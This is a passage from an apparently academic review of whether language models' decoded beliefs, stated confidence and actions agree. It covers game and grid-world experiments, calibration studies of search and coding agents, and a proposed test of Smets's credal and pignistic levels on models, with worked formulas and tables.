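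The researchers trained probes to predict the hidden facts of each game from a model's activations just before it acted. They called these predictions the model's internal beliefs and compared them with the model's answers when asked. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in the impostor game, for which they had to use a cruder decoding method.

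They also tested whether beliefs changed correctly as evidence came in. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, equally likely at first. Type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time. When the opponent plays A, the odds of type 1 should be multiplied by

0.28 / 0.63 ≈ 0.44,

which reduces its probability from 50% to about 31%. A model that made only half of this change, measured on the logarithm of the odds, would stop at 40%. Early in the games, Llama's decoded beliefs moved by about the right amount. Later they moved too little, and by round 10 the correlation between actual and correct changes in the models' decoded beliefs had fallen to less than half its initial value. Stated beliefs also became less coherent over time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, deteriorated more slowly.

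To compare the model's actions with its beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief. This response had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and play with perfect knowledge of the opponent's probabilities scores 1, Llama scored 0.344. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have raised its score to about 0.975, closing 96.2% of the gap to 1.

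These figures make the gap look worse than it is. The 95% counts gains of any size, and it compares the best response with the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still fall slightly short. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used only the model's most probable action, so the way the 95% was calculated doesn't explain the whole gap.

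The payoffs were also random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one action pays more whatever the opponent does. Picking the other action in these games is a mistake regardless of what the model believes about the opponent. Llama's preference for the letter A also caused some mistakes. It often gave action A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first.

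It is also unclear whether the model holds the decoded belief. A simple predictor that saw only the payoffs and past moves estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well as the probe did. The probe may therefore have been counting past moves recorded in the activations, without the model ever forming an estimate. But the probe also decoded harder facts that the predictor could not, such as the opponent's type, so the activations contain more than a record of the moves. Sobotka and colleagues reply that the model should have used any accurate information so easily available to it. That is a fair criticism of the model's play, but it doesn't show that the model acted against its own belief.

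The results for stated beliefs showed the same pattern, and they avoid this problem because they involve no decoder. The researchers could also test stated beliefs in a newer closed model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model could have raised its expected payoff by playing a best response to its stated belief in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. Random choice would miss the best action about half the time with two actions and two thirds of the time with three, so the added chance of error from a third action explains only a small part of the increase.

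Putting the decoded belief into the prompt changed the open models' actions but didn't reliably improve their payoffs. This is further evidence that a written belief can change an action without improving it.

### Measuring the gap by lost value

Counting wrong choices treats a trivial slip and a disastrous one alike. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead measured how much value an action loses. Let b(s) be the decoded probability that the agent is in state s, and let v(s, a) be the value to the agent of the situation that action a would lead to. For an agent that takes action a,

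belief-action gap = max Σ b(s) v(s, a′) − Σ b(s) v(s, a),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ it could have taken and the sums are over the states.

Suppose an agent in a maze is at X with probability 0.6 or at Y with probability 0.4, and can go left or up:

| Action | Value at X | Value at Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Up | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

If the agent goes up, the gap is 6.0 − 4.4 = 1.6. The gap is still 1.6 if the agent turns out to be at Y, where going up was the better move, because the measure compares the action with the agent's belief, not with its actual position.

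Uncertainty causes a separate loss. An agent that knew where it was would go left at X and up at Y, for an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2. An agent that acts well on its belief averages 6.0, so knowing the state would add 3.2. The two losses add up to 4.8, the difference between the average from the agent's actual choice and the average it could have achieved with perfect knowledge.

In October 2026, Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on a task in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. They analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. At each step, the model saw the whole grid but not its earlier moves. The researchers had it choose an action before reasoning and again afterwards, and at both points they decoded its beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They estimated its values using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding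 values that would make the observed moves likely.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43%, although the decoded belief became less precise. On grid positions that the probe hadn't seen in training, its best guess was within one square of the correct position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues concluded that reasoning can make actions match beliefs more closely without making the beliefs more precise.

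However, a vaguer belief can shrink the gap even if the action and the values stay the same. If the probabilities of X and Y in the example become 0.5 each, left and up are both worth 5, and the gap for going up falls from 1.6 to 0. The study's figures fit this explanation. Before reasoning, the gap was 0.514 on decisions where every probe was right and the entropy was 1.106, but only 0.316 on unfamiliar positions, where the entropy was 2.788. Scoring the actions chosen before and after reasoning against the same belief and values would show how much of the improvement came from better choices.

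It is also odd to describe the model as uncertain about a position it can see. The decoded uncertainty may come more from the probe than from the model. When the researchers asked the model directly in 15 positions whether neighbouring squares were blocked, it was right every time, while the probes made mistakes.

The values are even less certain. They predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The method is also partly circular, because it chooses values that make the agent's moves look sensible and then measures how sensible they look. Moves that are easier to predict tend to have a smaller gap. Since the researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, 0.467 and 0.268 may not be in the same units.

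The model's reports provide simpler evidence, with no need to estimate values. In three cases, it moved towards a wall even though it correctly reported, in response to a separate query, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, and the separate query may have brought out information that the model hadn't used when it moved.

In a larger analysis, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for its next move and six facts about its position. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes coincided with a report switching between right and wrong. Most changes of plan therefore had a cause other than a corrected or mistaken belief about these facts. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, so the timing of a question can determine which move its answer is compared with.

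Text in the model's reasoning strongly affected its choice of move. When the researchers added the claim that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 0.7. It switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

### Coding and research agents

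All three studies used artificial worlds. Their most detailed results come from one model in the chess and grid studies and three open models in the strategic games. There is little comparable evidence from deployed coding or research agents. The available studies mostly measure whether an agent's confidence predicts success, rather than comparing it with the agent's next choice.

Li and colleagues had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Concordance between stated confidence and success was 0.85 at the end of a run but at most 0.60 halfway through. Average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

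The researchers attribute the weak early signal to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is correct. In command-line tasks, where early actions change files and are harder to undo, three models changed direction less often, and the halfway concordance was between 0.66 and 0.78.

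These records could be used to test whether an agent's stated confidence is consistent with its actions. If the confidence refers to the agent's current line of search, low confidence should make the agent more likely to try another. In the search for the headmaster, the agent changed direction twice as its confidence fell, as a consistent agent might, but this is only one example. The test would also need a clearer question about confidence, since an agent can be confident of finding the answer eventually while doubting its current approach.

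Li and colleagues found that restarting a run when the agent's final stated confidence was below 90% gave more correct answers, for a similar number of steps, than making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped during the run. But software decided when to restart, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would have acted on their own doubts.

Studies of coding agents also don't show whether an agent itself becomes more cautious when its confidence is low. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 completed between 22% and 35% of their tasks, and all three overestimated their success. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) uses activations at the moment of action to predict whether a coding task will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures calibration and how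 well confidence identifies steps that are safe to carry out.

A designer can instead build a connection between stated beliefs and actions into the agent. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes an agent in which one model writes down its beliefs, using a word to say how likely each one is, and a second model acts on that summary instead of the full history. In text-based games, the written beliefs became more accurate over successive steps. The second model can still choose an action that doesn't fit the stated likelihoods. *Confident at the moment of action* notes that the researchers trained the beliefs to improve performance and never checked them against the actions they led to.

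## How Smets's distinction could be tested on a language model

If a model's stated confidence doesn't match the odds implied by its bets, the two numbers could come from Smets's credal and pignistic levels. This explanation requires that the model have degrees of belief and that one of its outputs report them. If both conditions hold, Smets's theory makes testable predictions about the model's bets.

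### Does a model have degrees of belief?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two meanings of "degree of belief". In the mentalist sense, it is a real mental state that, together with desires, causes the agent's behaviour. In the behaviourist sense, it is a number an observer infers from the agent's choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain rules chooses as though it were maximising expected utility with a unique set of probabilities. Keeling and Street think that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean the mentalist sense, because their evidence is the model's reports and repeated answers, not its choices.

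They considered it plausible that models have degrees of belief in this sense, but found the evidence inconclusive. A probe of a model's activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, but it could also do so if the activations represented desires that happened to match the truth. A model's statements about its confidence are also weak evidence, since it learned to talk that way from people.

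Even if models have degrees of belief, the usual measurements may miss them. A stated figure is one of several the model might have given. The results of repeated sampling depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Token probabilities apply to words, not claims, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, for example, a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a degree of belief. Smets's theory doesn't help here, because the probability that a model will write "unsure" is not the amount of belief it leaves uncommitted.

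Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents its beliefs: it should be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it. They warn that coherence alone is weak evidence, because they expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent. Kumaran's steering of Gemma 4 is evidence that the model uses the state he altered, but that state predicted the model's decisions much better than it predicted the truth.

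An experimenter testing Smets's theory also needs to be careful with the coherence standard, because accepting only representations in which the values for a claim and its denial add up to 1 rules out most belief functions before the test begins.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a third view, that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. Someone who holds this view could accept a credal level on the evidence of bets alone if an agent's bets changed with the list of alternatives, as Smets expects. No single probability function would then predict all the bets, but one belief function might. Bets on only one list would not be enough, because they depend only on the agent's pignistic probabilities.

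### Which output could report the credal level?

Two of the three usual measures of a model's uncertainty can't show belief that is committed to neither a claim nor its denial, because the values in each always add up to 1. These are the shares of rival answers in repeated sampling and the token probabilities for "True" and "False" after the experimenter has rescaled them. The third measure, stated confidence, can show such belief, but asking for a probability is asking for a pignistic number. The experimenter would instead have to ask separately how strongly the evidence supports the claim and how strongly it supports the denial, and explain that the two answers can add up to less than 1.

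A model's training data probably covers belief functions, so the model could answer such questions without holding any beliefs of that form. The important evidence is whether its answers predict the bets it makes when it can't see those answers.

The two support questions should also be asked in separate conversations, so that the model can't fit its second answer to its first. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities from a single dialogue generally obeyed the basic rules of probability, while those from separate conversations could be open to a Dutch book. Some of the gap between the two answers' total and 1 will therefore be noise, so the experimenter should ask each question many times and average the answers.

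### A test with two alternatives

Suppose a model states support a for a claim and c for its denial. The belief left open is 1 − a − c, and Smets's rule splits it equally, so the betting probability of the claim is

a + (1 − a − c)/2 = (1 + a − c)/2.

If a is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the model should bet as if the claim had a probability of (1 + 0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7. If it can choose between a prize that pays out if the claim is true and the same prize with a known chance of winning, it should switch to the second option when the known chance rises above 70%.

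Other rules for getting from the reports to a bet give different numbers:

| Rule | a = 0.6, c = 0.2 | a = 0.6, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Smets's equal split | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Plausibility transformation | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Rescaling the reports to add up to 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Treating the stated support as the probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Walley's buying and selling prices | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.60 and 1.00 |

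One-sided evidence, as in the last column, makes the rules easier to tell apart. If single reports vary by about 10 percentage points, as they did in the medical study, the average of 100 reports would vary by about 1 point, which is precise enough to tell 0.80 from 0.71.

The belief left open can't be negative, so the betting probability can't be lower than the stated support. If the model reports support of 0.6 for a claim but bets as though its probability were 0.5, the pignistic transformation can't be the whole explanation. The bets might reflect aversion to risk or ambiguity, insensitivity to the stakes, or a belief that the model didn't report. Using a known chance removes the effect of risk aversion. Running the same test on the denial helps detect ambiguity aversion. Smets's agent would switch at 70% for the claim and 30% for the denial, which add up to 100%, while an ambiguity-averse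 agent's switching points would add up to less.

The test still works if the model mistakenly reports plausibilities instead of support. If support is 0.6 for the claim and 0.2 for its denial, the plausibilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and the formula gives (1 + 0.8 − 0.4)/2 = 0.7, the same result as with the support values. The lower limit no longer applies, however, because a betting probability can be below the plausibility.

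The test has a serious weakness because the formula is also the average of a and 1 − c. A Bayesian with a single probability for the claim could report it directly as a and again through the denial as 1 − c. If the reports are noisy, their average is a natural estimate of that probability. A Bayesian who believes the claim to degree 0.7 but understates both answers by 0.1 will also report 0.6 and 0.2 and bet at 0.7. Bets that match the formula are therefore only weak evidence of a credal level.

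### Splitting the alternatives more finely

The two kinds of agent differ when the list of alternatives changes. If the claim has support of 0.6 and its denial 0.2, splitting the denial into three possibilities lowers the claim's pignistic probability only from 0.70 to 0.65. The drop is larger when the agent knows less.

Suppose four people stand in a village election and a source says that Ada won. The model assigns the source a reliability of 0.2 and has no other information about the candidates. Smets's agent would put 0.2 of its belief on Ada and 0.8 on the four candidates as a group. If it can bet only on whether Ada won, its betting probability for her is 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. If it can bet separately on each candidate, that probability is 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4. A Bayesian who began with equal probabilities for the four candidates would use 0.4 in both cases.

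Both versions of the prompt must name all four candidates, since a Bayesian would treat the number of candidates as evidence. The experimenter should also tell the model that a coin toss decided which bets to offer, so that it can't infer anything about who won from the choice of bets.

A change from 0.6 to 0.4 still wouldn't prove that the model has a belief function, because people make the same change for another reason. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probability judgments lean towards giving every listed event an equal share. Someone asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may start from 1/2, while someone asked which day will be the hottest may start from 1/7. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Bayesians call this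 *partition dependence* and treat it as a bias, since the chance that Sunday will be the hottest day doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Fox and Clemen found it in five studies, including one of leading experts in decision analysis. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study, also supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected.

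The bias toward equal shares and Smets's rule can produce identical numbers. A person who gives 20% of the weight to evidence for Ada and 80% to equal shares also arrives at 0.6 and 0.4. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject. Smets's rule has a similar effect, because more evidence usually leaves less belief to divide equally.

The reports can separate the two explanations. In Smets's theory, changing the list affects the bets but not the support:

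| Agent | Report, two alternatives | Bet, two alternatives | Report, four alternatives | Bet, four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smets's agent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Partition-dependent agent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale let people express ignorance directly by giving a lower and an upper probability, but the answers still depended on how the possibilities were listed. The same might be true of a model that has learned from human writing. If its stated support changed with the list, we couldn't tell from the experiment whether the model had a credal level.

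Some evidence suggests that models' estimates depend on how a question divides its subject. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* found that models' estimates for a whole population often disagreed with the total implied by their estimates for its parts, and that adding up the parts gave better answers than asking directly. The models were estimating facts about groups, not betting, so these results don't test Smets's prediction. The betting experiments described earlier don't either, because they didn't compare bets on the same claim under different lists.

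### Do models' probabilities add up?

If models reported support, their figures for a claim and its denial should add up to less than 1 when they know little. The best recent evidence shows almost no shortfall. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, short sets of records and asked for related probabilities in separate conversations. In every model, the probabilities for a complete list of possibilities typically added up to within 0.02 of 1. However, the prompts asked for a single probability and supplied base rates in numbers or words, which left little room for ignorance. Smets's agent would also give figures that add up to 1 if it knew all the relevant chances.

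Potash's main test was harder. In one example, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from past reports whether one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

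The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger discrepancies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Belief left open is unlikely to be the cause, since the same models' probabilities for the *Gazette*-style possibilities added up to 1. The discrepancies can also help identify inaccurate answers, because answers with large discrepancies were two to five times further from the truth than answers with small ones.

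In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) had a Qwen reasoning model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and state its confidence after each answer. For each question, they grouped matching answers and added up the average confidence of the groups. The totals were far above 1, which is the most that degrees of support for competing answers can add up to. They differed from 1 by about 5 on average, because the model was nearly certain of one answer in one run and of a different answer in the next.

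Overconfidence about whichever answer it had just written is a simpler explanation of the Qwen model's high figures than reading them as Smets's plausibilities. A follower of Smets could point out that an agent in total ignorance gives every answer a plausibility of 1. But with six possible answers, such an agent would bet on each at only 1/6, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment mostly kept answering under heavy penalties, as though their high figures were probabilities.

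Some contradictions would be errors in Smets's theory too. Matta and colleagues compared two-step questions with versions that gave the model the answer to the first step. The second version should be easier, but the model's confidence was lower on it 31% of the time. They measured confidence by sampling 16 answers per question, so chance will account for some of these cases. The rest can't come from a belief function, because neither support nor plausibility can be higher for a claim than for something the claim implies.

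A model's reports can leave some belief uncommitted and still not form a belief function. Suppose a model states no support for any of three suspects alone but support of 0.5 for each pair. Each pair's support must then come from mass on the pair itself, so the three pairs would need a total mass of 1.5, which exceeds the maximum of 1. In Walley's theory, these are acceptable lower probabilities for someone who knows only that no suspect's probability is above 0.5. Asking about pairs can therefore distinguish Smets's theory from Walley's, which asking only about a claim and its denial can't do.

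Failures to follow Bayes' theorem are just as ambiguous. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, from May 2026, measured how far models' revised probabilities were from those Bayes' theorem gives. Some methods for having a model incorporate evidence came close. With others, the model seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, and it often did better on the task. The study concludes that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong, so revising them correctly preserved the mistake. A model that departs from Bayes' theorem may therefore be compensating for poor probabilities rather than holding a belief function.

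Irrelevant details can also cause contradictions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* reports that adding them could make forecasts ten times as incoherent, which nothing in Smets's theory would justify. The choice of vocabulary matters too. Petridis and colleagues found that the numbers models assign to opposite expressions add up to less than 100, as people's do. An experimenter who collected support in words could mistake this gap for belief that the model hasn't committed to either side.

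Training may soon make the question harder to study. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, a companion paper by Matta and colleagues, introduces a set of tests called CoherenceBench and a training method that penalises a model whenever someone could construct a Dutch book against its stated probabilities. The method made those probabilities more coherent than training on correct answers did. A model trained this way would learn to report probabilities that add up to 1, regardless of what it had learned about the limits of its evidence.

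### Models that output belief functions

In *Random-Set Large Language Models*, Mubashar, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) built a version of the credal level into language models by altering them to predict a belief function over the next token. A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens has too many possible sets to use them all, so they used only single tokens and clusters of similar ones. The model calculates masses from its predictions, converts them into pignistic probabilities and uses those to pick the token.

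An ordinary language model might continue "Joe likes to play" with "baseball" or "basketball", at 50% each. A belief function can put 0.5 on each word if both are good continuations, or put the whole mass on the pair if it is unclear which is right. Both assignments give each word a pignistic probability of 0.5. On two sets of questions, versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Phi-2 that output belief functions gave more correct answers than the standard models, and the amount of belief left uncommitted showed promise for flagging false answers.

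The training method makes the amount of mass on clusters hard to interpret. For each set, the model learns to predict 1 if the set contains the actual next token and 0 if it doesn't. The best prediction is the probability that the token is in the set, which is exactly the sum of the probabilities of the set's members. A perfectly trained model would therefore put no mass on clusters. Mass on a cluster reflects an imperfect fit, which could come from a lack of evidence or from some other limitation of the training. It also concerns the next token, not the truth of a claim. Nothing in the training would make the model accept a bet offered in words at the pignistic probability.

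Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a set of probability functions instead. They train several adapters, small additions to a fixed model, on the same data with different settings. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any adapter gives it. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above every other answer's upper probability. If answer A's range is 0.50 to 0.70 and B's is 0.20 to 0.40, it picks A. If the ranges are 0.45 to 0.70 and 0.25 to 0.50, it returns both because they overlap.

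On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to one answer 73–91% of the time and was right in 89–98% of those cases. When the researchers corrupted the text the questions were about, it committed less often, with the rate falling from 87–92% to 65–71%. On open-ended questions, it was more accurate than two established methods that answered the same share of questions, by up to 19 percentage points on one question set and 9.5 on another.

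This system is closer to Walley's theory than to Smets's because it can decline to choose in cases where Smets's agent would calculate a single probability and act on it. Its ranges also depend on the design, since adding an adapter can widen a range but never narrow it. Both systems could still help validate the two tests. Their designers can read the belief function or the probability ranges directly, so an experimenter could add a betting program that follows a known rule and check whether the tests identify that rule from its bets.

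### Reports that no event can settle

Suppose a model says there is a 20% chance that it is conscious. Keeling and Street note that a model could have degrees of belief without having experiences, so the report might express a real belief even if the model is not conscious. But nobody can check the report's calibration, because no agreed observation would show whether the model is conscious. An ordinary bet on the claim would never pay out, so the model's willingness to bet implies nothing about its belief.

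A bet on what a future panel of experts will conclude could pay out, but it would measure something else. If the model thinks that the panel will be right 70% of the time either way, its probability that the panel will call it conscious is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

If the model thinks the panel will do no better than a coin toss, the figure is 0.5 whatever the model believes about itself. The observer would need to know the model's opinion of the panel to recover the 20%.

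In other choices, as in human studies, probabilities are hard to separate from values. A model might give up 10 points to avoid a task that would be unpleasant if the model were conscious. If 10 points is the most it would give up, the choice fits a 0.2 probability of being conscious and a harm worth 50 points, or a 0.5 probability and a harm worth 20. The model's stated dislike of the task wouldn't show which is right, because nobody can check that report either.

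If the 20% is a betting probability in Smets's sense, it could reflect support of 0.2 for being conscious and 0.8 for not being conscious, or no support for being conscious, 0.6 for not being conscious and 0.4 left open between them. It would also depend on the list of alternatives. Under total ignorance, the probability of being conscious would be 1/2 if the alternatives were conscious and not conscious, but 3/4 if the list divided consciousness into three kinds.

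When no decision depends on the answer, a model could report its support for each possibility and how much belief it leaves open, instead of a single probability. If the question were whether the model is conscious, nobody could check either kind of report against the truth, but the fuller one could let a reader distinguish strong evidence against consciousness from little evidence either way.
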